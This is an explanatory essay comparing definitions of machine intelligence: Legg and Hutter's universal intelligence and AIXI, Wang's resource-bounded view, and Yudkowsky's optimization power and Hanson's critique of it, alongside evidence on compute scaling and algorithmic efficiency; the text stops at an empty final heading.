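# Intelligence as efficiency: competing definitions and the evidence from scaling

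## Capability, compute and efficiency: three things that can be measured

Researchers disagree about whether a definition of machine intelligence should account for the resources a system uses. Some rate a system only by what it achieves, as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter do with universal intelligence, a mathematical measure of how much reward an agent collects across many environments. Others rate what a system achieves relative to the computation, data, time or energy it uses. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of reasoning, similarly measures a system's skill relative to its built-in knowledge and experience. The choice matters in practice because AI developers have made their systems much better by using much more computation, and that progress looks different under the two kinds of definition.

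Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its risks, recalls an early version of the disagreement in *Effortless Technique* (2007). During a discussion of how to define intelligence at AGI '06, a 2006 meeting on artificial general intelligence, an unnamed researcher suggested measuring an agent's intelligence by its processing cycles per second, bits of memory and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky replied by citing the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that lines of code, usually counted as produced, should be counted as spent. Yudkowsky argued that memory and processing power should also be counted as spent, because an agent that needs more of them to accomplish the same task is less intelligent. In another post, *Optimization*, he tells what seems to be the same story and defines intelligence as what a system accomplishes divided by the resources it used.

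Some of Yudkowsky's readers disagreed with him. One early commenter held that two agents that accomplish the same task are equally intelligent, however much memory each uses. A much later reader thought Yudkowsky had missed the point and changed the question by adding the words "to accomplish the same task". In this reader's view, the researcher was anticipating the scaling hypothesis, roughly the idea that more compute by itself brings more capability.

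The later reader is right about the added words. Once the task is fixed, extra hardware can only count as waste. If the task is left open, extra hardware may let the agent do new things, which can be tested by experiment. Crediting the researcher with foresight requires a more generous reading. Yudkowsky describes the proposal in a single sentence, where hardware is a *measure* of intelligence, whereas in the scaling hypothesis it is a cause. A computer with vast memory and no useful program would score well on the researcher's measure but accomplish nothing. Measuring only efficiency also gives absurd results. Yudkowsky himself objects to a metric that "makes me dumber than a rock", since an agent that used no computing power and wanted nothing would score highest.

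### Counting compute

Compute is the amount of calculation a system performs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), which models competition between states over AI, treats FLOP as a stock and FLOPS as a flow. A machine running at one petaFLOPS (10¹⁵ operations per second) performs 86,400 petaFLOP in a day, because a day has 86,400 seconds. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of the report. A machine sustaining 10¹⁸ operations per second would need a little over three years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

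Training compute goes into producing a model, and developers spend it once. Inference compute goes into running the finished model, and somebody spends it every time the model works on a task. For a language model, both depend on the model's size and on how much text passes through it. Size means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Text comes in tokens, fragments that are often about as long as a short word. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on scaling, uses a common approximation: running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. In training, the model must also work backwards through its own calculation to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs twice as much as the forward run. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so

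training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Writing a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP, so the model could write about three billion such answers before it had used as much compute as its training did. In general, a model reaches that point once it has processed three times as many tokens in use as it did in training. A model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers reaches it after fewer answers.

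Compute efficiency is the capability a system delivers for a given amount of compute. Researchers tend to measure instead how much compute, for training or for inference, a given level of performance requires. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines algorithmic efficiency this way. Sample efficiency is the skill a system gains for a given amount of data or experience.

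These two kinds of efficiency can come apart, and some old results on image recognition show it nicely. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much training compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. GoogLeNet matched it after an eleventh as many passes through the training images. Each pass cost about 2.6 times as much compute, however, so the overall saving was only 4.3-fold. The first ShuffleNet needed about a quarter as many passes as AlexNet, a much smaller improvement, but its passes were 5.5 times cheaper and it saved 21-fold overall. Anyone who charges for experience will prefer GoogLeNet, and anyone who charges for compute will prefer ShuffleNet. (A pass goes over the same pictures again, so the comparison counts how often a network looks at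 the data. It does not count how many different pictures it needs.)

### Two invented systems

When a system's score on a test depends on how much compute it gets, there are three things to measure: the level, which is the score at a stated budget; the output per unit of resource; and the gain from adding resources, such as the extra points from a tenfold increase in compute. People use "efficient" for the output per unit and sometimes for the gain, which causes a lot of confusion.

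Take two invented systems. System A scores 60% with 1 unit of compute and gains 3 points with each tenfold increase. System B scores 30% with 1 unit and gains 30 points with each tenfold increase. In symbols, with C for the number of units:

A's score = 60 + 3 × log₁₀ C

B's score = 30 + 30 × log₁₀ C

At 1 unit, A has twice B's score. At 100 units, A has 66% and B has 90%. The order has reversed without any change to either system. The costs of reaching particular scores look like this:

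| Score required | Units A needs | Units B needs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 10 |
| 63.3% | about 13 | about 13 |
| 80% | about 4.6 million | about 46 |
| 90% | 10 billion | 100 |

Which system is more efficient depends on the target score. System A needs a tenth as much compute as B to reach 60%, but 100,000 times as much to reach 80%. Their lines cross at a little over 63%, where they need equal compute.

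Dividing the score by the compute does not help, because the ratio favors whichever system uses the least compute. When compute rises from 1 unit to 100, A's score per unit falls from 60 to 0.66 and B's falls from 30 to 0.9, even though both systems have improved. The ratio must fall whenever returns diminish this steeply. This is roughly the rock problem again, and it is why most careful comparisons fix a level of performance and compare the resources needed to reach it, as Yudkowsky's reply did with "the same task".

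Real scores cannot keep rising in a straight line, because they cannot pass 100%, which B would reach at about 215 units. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, therefore use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Holding the release period and the developer constant, they found that ten times more training compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to lift a model from 50% to about 69%, or from 90% to about 95%. The percentage-point gain from adding compute therefore depends on the model's starting score.

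### Effective compute

Developers have had more compute each year and have also learned to use it better. Effective compute is meant to capture both in one measure, by multiplying physical compute by the gain from better algorithms since some reference date. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives the example of new methods that halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance every 12 months. Effective compute then doubles every 12 months, even if physical compute stays the same.

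Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate of the growth in effective compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They asked the reader to imagine scaling up the models of 2012, with more parameters, more data and a little tuning, until they matched the systems of 2018. They called this part of their paper speculative, with reason. The 25-fold figure comes from a modest level of image recognition, but the 300,000-fold figure comes from the largest runs, many of which had nothing to do with recognizing images. They guessed that 25 was too low for the largest runs.

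Any such figure needs a reference level, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) stresses that effective compute is a relative metric. If invented system A is the old method and B is the new one, switching to B multiplies effective compute by 0.1 at the 60% level, which is a loss, but by 100,000 at the 80% level. A single multiplier can describe a switch between methods at every level only if both methods gain equally from each tenfold increase in compute, so that their lines run parallel.

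Mertens and colleagues assume parallel lines, meaning that extra compute has the same effect throughout their period. Models from the last part of the period scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first part with the same compute and comparable developers. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, so the improvement in methods was equivalent to about 0.88 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. Since 10 to the power 0.88 is about 7.5, they estimate that shared algorithmic progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 in roughly a year and a half. They found no statistically significant change over time in the effect of extra compute, which supports the assumption for this set of models.

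A single multiplier does not fit every comparison. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of two designs, the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token after another, and the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. They compared how much compute each design needed to reduce its prediction error to a given target. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at an easier target (an adjusted error of 3.4) and 29 times more efficient at a stricter one (2.5). Unlike A and B, the two designs did not change places within the range of the experiment, but the size of the advantage depended heavily on the target. Gundlach and colleagues therefore replace the single multiplier with a function of compute, f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new one matches it with C divided by f(C), and f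 may grow as C grows. The largest models in these runs had under 30 million parameters, so any estimate of f at the scale of commercial systems is an extrapolation.

Not every improvement behaves like this. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with an early-style one, the lines were close to parallel and a single multiplier was adequate. The evidence from image recognition is mixed. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* criticizes Hernandez and Brown for choosing a low performance threshold, which tends to understate progress. Hernandez and Brown had also worried about this, but when they tried a higher threshold, they found almost the same rate, with the compute required halving every 17 months instead of every 16.

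### Why forecasters care

If capability comes mainly from compute, then chips, electricity and money limit it, and a forecaster can learn a good deal by counting data centres. If it comes mainly from efficiency, better methods can raise it on existing hardware, and a chip shortage would not hold it back for long. Mertens and colleagues find evidence of both. Among the best models, higher training compute accounts for 80–90% of the differences in performance, and they conclude that progress there may slow significantly if compute stops growing at its past rate. Methods matter far more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold. Their main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which use extra compute at inference, and their training figures for large proprietary models are outside estimates. When they added ten reasoning models,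 progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, though that was still the largest factor. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) separates the calculation a model requires from the hardware, power and time needed to carry it out. Better chips and software can deliver more FLOP from the same electricity, so the power supply alone does not fix the amount of compute. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that some methods give their full benefit only at large scale, forecasters should expect better algorithms to make up for less of a compute shortage than their past record suggests.

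## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence: performance with no charge for compute

Legg and Hutter published their measure of universal intelligence in 2007. It covers all the environments that a computer could simulate and gives the most weight to simple ones. They deliberately left out compute, arguing that a definition of intelligence should not include limits on resources.

### From 70 definitions to one sentence

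Legg and Hutter (2007) began by collecting 70-odd definitions of intelligence from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*. Some are little help, such as the psychologist Edwin Boring's remark that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure, but Legg and Hutter found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features in one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The definition doesn't mention learning or understanding because Legg and Hutter regard them as means by which an agent succeeds.

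Speed and economy do not appear either, although several definitions in the collection mention them. The AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, for instance, define intelligence as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what looks like an immense search space.

### Building the formula

Legg and Hutter (2007) then expressed the sentence mathematically in *Universal Intelligence*. In each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, but the actions that earn reward differ between environments. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and it wins the coins if it guesses right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are strongly biased, a good agent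 eventually notices and changes its guess.

Formally, the agent (written π) is a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment (written μ) is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. The agent's inner workings don't matter, so it could be a program or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard.

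Comparing agents by total reward requires deciding how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every turn from the start, while another explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every turn. After 100 turns the first agent has 90 and the second has 36, but the second catches up at 640 turns and leads from then on. Researchers usually discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but then rewards beyond some horizon hardly matter, and for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. An agent's expected total in an environment, V, then always lies between 0 and 1, and the way each environment assigns rewards determines how much early success counts.

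Legg and Hutter include every environment of this kind whose probabilities a program can calculate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter choose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth value is 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as the right answer, so they reward using Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to do the same on average, so they gave simpler environments more weight.

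They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print zeros in a loop. A long irregular string usually has high complexity, since no program much shorter than the string itself will print it. A program also needs a computer to run on, so K depends on the choice of a *reference machine*, a theoretical computer that can run any program. Each bit has two possible values, so Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for every additional bit, which gives a weight of 2 to the power of −K. The whole formula is

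Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the environments μ, and Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

### A specialist and a generalist

An invented case has only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 10 bits. A specialist has mastered the 10-bit environment and earns nothing in the other two. A generalist does fairly well in the two simpler environments and badly in the 10-bit one.

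| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Weighted total** | | **about 0.001** | **about 0.18** |

The specialist scores 1 × 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The generalist scores 0.6/4 + 0.5/16 + 0.1/1,024, or about 0.181, which is more than 180 times as much. A perfect reward in the complex environment adds about as much to a score as an extra 0.004 of reward in the simplest one.

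Legg and Hutter also use universal intelligence to compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a very simple learner. The learner keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. It would be hopeless at chess, but it would learn basic regularities in a great many environments, whereas Deep Blue can only play chess. The learner therefore has the higher universal intelligence. Deep Blue's powerful hardware counts neither for nor against it in this comparison.

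*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that, under this steep weighting, an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. No single environment above 100 bits can add as much as 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to a score, although there are infinitely many such environments.

### AIXI, and why nobody can compute the score

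The measure grew out of Hutter's earlier work on AIXI, his theoretical design for a perfect agent, whose Υ no other agent can exceed. AIXI treats every computable environment as a possible description of its world. It first gives each one the weight 2 to the power of −K, then adjusts the weights as observations come in. Before each action, it considers every possible future under every environment that still fits those observations and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

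Nobody can build AIXI, however, because nobody can compute K in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that produces a given object, one would have to know what all the shorter programs do. Some of them run forever, and no general method can identify all of these. Legg and Hutter say that even if K were known, calculating expected rewards would be infeasible in practice. The score also contains K, so it has the same problem. Legg (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describes it as "only asymptotically computable", which means that a calculation can approach the value but cannot reach it exactly.

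Legg and Hutter think a definition can still be valid despite this, and they cite randomness as a precedent. A truly random sequence has no pattern, and no one can check a sequence for every possible pattern. But if mathematicians defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter think it is better to define the ideal and then improve the tests.

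For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest trying an agent in a large sample of environments and replacing K with something computable. One candidate is Leonid Levin's Kt complexity, which takes account of a program's running time as well as its length. The program here is the one that generates the environment, so the test would still not penalize the agent for its own computation.

### The choice of reference machine

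If two reference machines can each run a program that imitates the other, switching between them changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the longer imitating program. This usually does little harm, but a difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000, which can reverse the order of two agents.

Suppose a new reference machine has the specialist's environment almost built in. That environment's complexity falls from 10 bits to 1, while the complexities of the other two environments rise from 2 and 4 bits to 12 and 14. No complexity has changed by more than 10 bits, but the specialist now scores 0.5 and the generalist about 0.05.

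Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change the order of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later showed that the problem was much worse. Leike and Hutter take any policy that a program can carry out, however poor, and construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. A suitable reference machine gives this environment a very large weight. An AIXI that uses this machine will follow the policy unless the reward it expects from doing so is already close to zero, because departing seems too likely to end all reward. It never tries anything else, so it never learns that it could have departed without this penalty.

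On an ordinary reference machine, such an AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, the score of an agent that avoids reward as expertly as AIXI normally seeks it. Leike and Hutter also show that an unmodified AIXI can score near the minimum if the measure is changed. They put nearly all the weight on an environment that punishes AIXI's first action forever and gives the maximum reward for any other. With the right choice of reference machine, any computable policy can score close to the maximum, including one that does nothing. They conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

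This conclusion rests on contrived machines, which Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural, but nobody has a good account of what makes a machine natural. They report that Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another and failed because the ranking he was looking for does not exist. Requiring a short translation program between the machine and some accepted standard does not help much, because somebody must still choose the standard. A rigged machine can also run ordinary programs well. If the threshold at which AIXI abandons the imposed policy is an expected reward of 0.001, the rigged machine can run all of the original machine's programs with at most 10 extra bits. (Simulating the rigged machine on the original takes more bits, because the program must describe the policy.) Until someone finds a principled way to choose the machine, a ranking by Υ depends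 partly on the choice made by whoever set up the measure.

### "Either superfluous, or wrong"

Legg and Hutter quote four definitions that account for limited resources. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, describe behavior that suits a system's ends and adapts to its environment "within some limits of speed and complexity". Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. David Poole says an intelligent agent, among other things, makes appropriate choices given finite computation and limited perception. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources".

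Legg and Hutter argue that adding computational limits to a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If the limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent already works under them, and a definition does not need to mention them. They suggest that the limits in the definitions of Newell and Simon, Kurzweil and Poole may be superfluous for this reason. If the limits are avoidable, including them is a mistake. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful model of computation and built machines that used it, Legg and Hutter think it would be odd to say that these machines were not intelligent. They add that people do not normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.

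The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for a human in conversation, and so passes the Turing test, by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Many people feel that such a machine would have no intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that an agent with a high Υ can solve a huge range of problems, and write that "we simply do not care whether the agent is efficient".

Leike and Hutter prove that such tables exist for their version of the measure. A table that stores AIXI's actions for enough turns scores as close to AIXI as one likes, because later rewards are worth almost nothing. But if an agent can receive ten different combinations of observation and reward in each turn, the table needs more than 10²⁰ entries to cover just 20 turns. Its Υ score is still the same as that of a short program that chooses the same actions.

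By contrast, *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines intelligence as a "resource-bounded capacity" to acquire, compress and use internal structure, and always ties it to finite energy, time and memory. Under this definition, a large random table is not intelligent merely because it has many entries. Block's table is harder to rule out because its entries are useful, but it compresses nothing and would need more memory than any real system has.

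Legg and Hutter say that a key goal of AI research is to find the algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation. This treats compute efficiency as separate from intelligence, and it does not raise an agent's Υ score. They point out that sample efficiency does raise the score, because an agent that learns quickly from data wastes fewer turns before it starts to collect reward.

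The rat example is a good argument against dividing what a system achieves by the resources it uses, as Yudkowsky does in *Optimization*. If the rat matched the human's performance with a fraction of the resources, division would rate the rat as far more intelligent. Most people would probably say instead that the two are equally intelligent and that the rat has the more efficient brain. The argument does not apply to definitions like Wang's, which treat limited resources as the conditions under which an agent has to work. Under his definition, a rat and a human who cope equally well can be equally intelligent.

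### Wang's reply

*Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that "insufficient knowledge and resources" in Wang's definition has three parts. The system is finite, so it lacks the space to store everything and the time to process everything. It is open, meaning its designers do not settle the content of its tasks in advance. It also works in real time, and most programs do not meet this last condition. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang gives the example of an algorithm that needs 3 seconds to solve a problem. A user who can wait only 2 seconds usually gets no result, and waiting another 4 seconds after the answer does not improve it.

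Wang knew that Legg and Hutter were calling his definition "wrong", and he answered them directly. He says every theory leaves things out, but none should leave out a defining feature of what it describes. AIXI has unlimited resources, and the hope is that researchers can judge practical systems by how closely they approximate it. Wang doubts this, because a limited system does not necessarily become more like an unlimited one as its resources grow. The two also have different standards of rationality. For example, a system with unlimited time should examine every possibility, while one with a deadline has to decide what to ignore.

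Wang (2019) also argues in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that the word "intelligence" is unnecessary when resources are sufficient. If someone already has an algorithm for a problem and a computer that can run it, "computation" describes the solution well enough. He observes that most people do not call a program that sorts a list intelligent. This may also explain why people stop regarding a problem as AI once a computer has solved it. Many AI researchers complain about this habit, but Wang thinks it is fair.

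Under Wang's definition, a much faster computer can still be intelligent if it adapts to tasks that exceed its means. The definition excludes only a machine with enough knowledge and resources for everything it might face. Wang would say that such a machine computes rather than being intelligent, while Legg and Hutter would put it at the top of their scale. Common usage seems to favor Legg and Hutter here, since most people would call a machine that could solve any problem immediately extremely intelligent. But nobody expects to meet such a machine, and Wang is trying to guide the design of systems that people can build.

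A more practical worry is that Wang's definition gives too little weight to results. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that adaptation in his sense has more to do with effort than with outcome, since a system may make full use of what it has and still fail. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people talk about animals and human experts.

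Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, moves even further from performance. He separates a system's skill at a given moment from the rate at which its skill grows, and he identifies intelligence with the rate. An ordinary program may be very skilled, but if its skill never changes, its intelligence in this sense is zero. Wang notes that this overlaps with Chollet's measure of skill-acquisition efficiency. When he compares versions of NARS, his own reasoning system, he also counts better use of computing time and memory as greater intelligence. His earlier work treated limited resources as a condition that every intelligent system must cope with, but here efficiency also helps determine which of two systems is more intelligent.

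### An environment that waits

In the "superfluous" half of their argument, Legg and Hutter assume that limits on computation already affect an agent's performance. This is true in the physical world, where a robot that calculates for too long misses the ball and a slow chess player runs out of time. If Υ worked this way, a separate penalty for slowness would count the same fault twice.

But in the formula, the agent and the environment take turns, which are numbered but not timed. The environment receives only the agent's action, so its reply can't depend on whether the agent took a microsecond or a billion years. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) raises the objection that two agents that act identically get the same Υ, even if one needs infinitely more computation to choose its actions. The argument therefore works for the one-sentence definition, if that definition refers to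 real environments with deadlines, but not for the formula, which has no deadlines.

A defender of the formula could try to put them back by treating each turn as one tick of a clock and counting "no action yet" as a possible action. A slow machine would then send "no action yet" while it calculates, and it would lose reward whenever the environment punishes delay. Legg and Hutter's framework permits this because the agent can be any rule, including one that describes a particular machine and its delays. However, the score would then belong to the program and its hardware together, so a faster processor could raise it without any change to the program. The definition also doesn't require this reading, and AIXI, which sets the top of the scale, completes an infeasible calculation within every turn.

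Another option is to change the measure. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* suggests a fixed limit on the computation an agent may use for each action, which would make the agent's own computation affect its score. It also suggests restating the definition with the Speed Prior, Jürgen Schmidhuber's weighting, which takes account of running time. Like Kt complexity, the Speed Prior favors environments that are quick to compute and does not by itself penalize the agent for the computation it uses.

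In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) include time in the score. They propose an "anytime" test, which gives a result whenever the tester stops it. According to anYnt's *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the web page of their project, the test should quickly find the subject's approximate level and improve the estimate the longer it runs. They hope that scientists will eventually use such tests to compare machines, humans and other animals, such as apes. A score that depends on time can penalize slowness, which Υ cannot. It still does not measure compute, because a subject that uses a thousand processors in parallel may answer sooner than a rival with one processor, even if it performs far more operations in total.

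## Yudkowsky's division by resources and Hanson's production function

Yudkowsky, like Legg and Hutter, starts from what an agent achieves, but he then divides that by the resources it used. He calls the achievement optimization power and measures it in bits. In 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, objected to how Yudkowsky accounted for resources, and Yudkowsky conceded a good deal. The exchange was a small part of their long debate about how quickly AI might improve, which MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, later published as a book.

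### Optimization power in bits

Optimization power describes how small a target an agent hits. To calculate it, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and counts those that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. He then compares that count with the total:

optimization power = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

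An agent that achieves the best of 1,024 outcomes has hit a target of one in 1,024, which is 10 bits. The second-best outcome would score 9 bits, because two outcomes are at least that good. Each extra bit halves the target, so 20 bits is about one in a million. If outcomes form a continuum, a measure of volume must replace the count.

Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the targets are usually tiny. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. The logarithm also makes bits add up across unrelated problems, which one reader of the post found odd. A machine that always solves a puzzle with eight possible states has 3 bits after the first solution and 6 after the second, although it is no better at puzzles. The reader suggested separating the bits an optimizer exerts on one occasion from the bits it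 is expected to exert on average.

An observer also has to know what the agent prefers. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses looks like a remarkable feat if somebody wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky's safeguard is to attribute a goal only when doing so improves predictions. Attributing a goal to a coin that always lands heads adds nothing, since "it always lands heads" already predicts every toss. A goal does help with Deep Blue because, as Yudkowsky writes in *Optimization*, it is much easier to predict that Deep Blue will win than to predict its moves.

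The choice of outcomes to include can change the score enormously. One commenter gave the example of searching for the shortest program that prints the human genome. Searching programs of up to 10 gigabytes is probably no harder than searching those of up to 1 gigabyte, because a sensible searcher starts with the short ones. But the larger space contains about 2^(72 billion) times as many programs, so the same solution scores about 72 billion bits higher. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate optimization power exactly for most real problems, and treats it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

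### Why Yudkowsky charges for resources

A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that if resource use doesn't count, the best optimizer is usually an exhaustive search. Hanson asked what distinguished optimization power from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely things. Another reader imagined telling the village idiot the password to a huge abandoned bank account. The idiot would then have far more optimization power than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

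Yudkowsky's full definition of intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes narrow specialists. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. He includes "efficient" mainly so that natural selection doesn't count as being as intelligent as human engineers. Natural selection works across many domains and has produced things that engineers cannot yet match, but it has had 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, something like 10⁴⁴ experiments. He thinks human engineers with the same time and as many trials would do overwhelmingly better.

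In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used. As an alternative, he suggested asking how much prior thought it would take to get the same result with equal or fewer resources. The discussion that followed was almost entirely about the division.

### Hanson's alternative

Hanson thought dividing by resources made little sense. He suggested using a production function, the formula economists use to relate output to several inputs. A farm's harvest, for example, depends on land, labor and machinery, and doubling only one of them rarely doubles the harvest. For a thinking system, the inputs might be compute, data and time. Its output on a task would also depend on features of the system itself, including its intelligence.

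Hanson's model for this is human IQ. Researchers can hold a person's other inputs within a normal range and study how output varies with IQ on different tasks. Hanson said that even this was hard, and that he did not know how to extend it to arbitrary systems and a very wide range of tasks. It would be difficult, for example, to decide which of a system's features to call its intelligence.

A production function also separates the average output per unit of resource from the marginal output, the gain from a little more. Take two invented systems, M and N, whose output in bits depends only on compute, C:

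M's output = 12 × √C

N's output = 8 × C

With 1 unit of compute, M achieves 12 bits and N achieves 8. At that point, extra compute raises M's output at a rate of 6 bits per unit, against 8 for N. M is therefore more efficient when measured by total output divided by total resources, but N would make better use of the next unit of compute. With 4 units, N achieves 32 bits to M's 24 and is ahead on both measures.

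Division has a further problem when there are several inputs, because they must first be added together. Suppose one program turns 4 units of compute and 9 of data into 6 units of output, and another gets the same output from 9 of compute and 4 of data. If data costs twice as much as compute, the first program uses 22 units' worth of resources and the second uses 17. If compute costs twice as much, the figures swap. Now suppose a researcher knows that the production function for both programs is

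output = q × √(compute × data),

where q stands for the quality of the program. Then q is 1 for both programs, whatever the prices are. The catch is that the researcher has to know the formula, and learning it would take many observations at different budgets.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2008) agreed in his reply, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, that dividing by resources was "a very naive method". In his example, one mind achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion floating-point operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, in the same domain and with the same preferences. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second was probably the better design.

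The best of a trillion random guesses is typically about a one-in-a-trillion outcome, or 40 bits. Doubling the guesses adds only one bit, so reaching 80 bits would take about a trillion trillion guesses. The second mind hit a target a trillion times smaller than the first mind's with twice the compute, but dividing bits by compute gives both the same score.

Yudkowsky said he really meant an ordering by performance with the same resources. He might have to settle for a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of systems but not others. A system ranks above another if it does better at every budget. M and N are unranked because M is ahead at 1 unit and N is ahead at 4. Even the two minds Yudkowsky compares are unranked on the evidence he gives because, as a commenter noticed, nobody knows what either would achieve with the other's budget.

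Yudkowsky was less willing to accept that economics could do better. Hanson had recommended partial derivatives, the rates at which output rises as one input increases. Yudkowsky asked whether dividing a small gain by a small amount of resource was much less naive than dividing the totals. His objection is reasonable for a single rate at a single budget. But Hanson was recommending the whole production function, which gives the output at every budget and so includes the comparison at equal resources that Yudkowsky wanted.

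Yudkowsky's harder question was how to value inputs and outputs that have no common unit. Computing cycles are interchangeable, but the things a mind produces with them often aren't. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. If someone draws on a thousand unique memories to write a unique essay, it is hard to measure how much they used or produced. Economists solve this with market prices, but he objected that this leaves the valuation to hedge funds, which need intelligence to do it. Prices also can't measure the intelligence of, say, a whole human economy, because a more capable system might value the same resources very differently.

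A system's internal trade-offs also do not reliably show what its resources are worth. If a mind would give up two units of processing for one unit of memory, memory may be twice as valuable, or the mind may be using its processors half as well as it could. Yudkowsky mentions the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's principle that a well-run AI should gain nothing by moving a little computing power from one task to another. Such an AI can use expected utility as a common measure for comparing its own algorithms. But an observer testing whether an AI is well run cannot assume that it follows this principle.

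Hanson had already granted that markets help with grouping and measuring inputs, and he said that Yudkowsky would have even more trouble without them. This seems right, because a production function can keep compute, data and memory separate, whereas Yudkowsky's original proposal has to combine them into a single total to divide by. A production function still needs some measure of output, though. Most of the valuation problem disappears when compute is the only input that varies and both systems take the same test.

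### Rarity and difficulty

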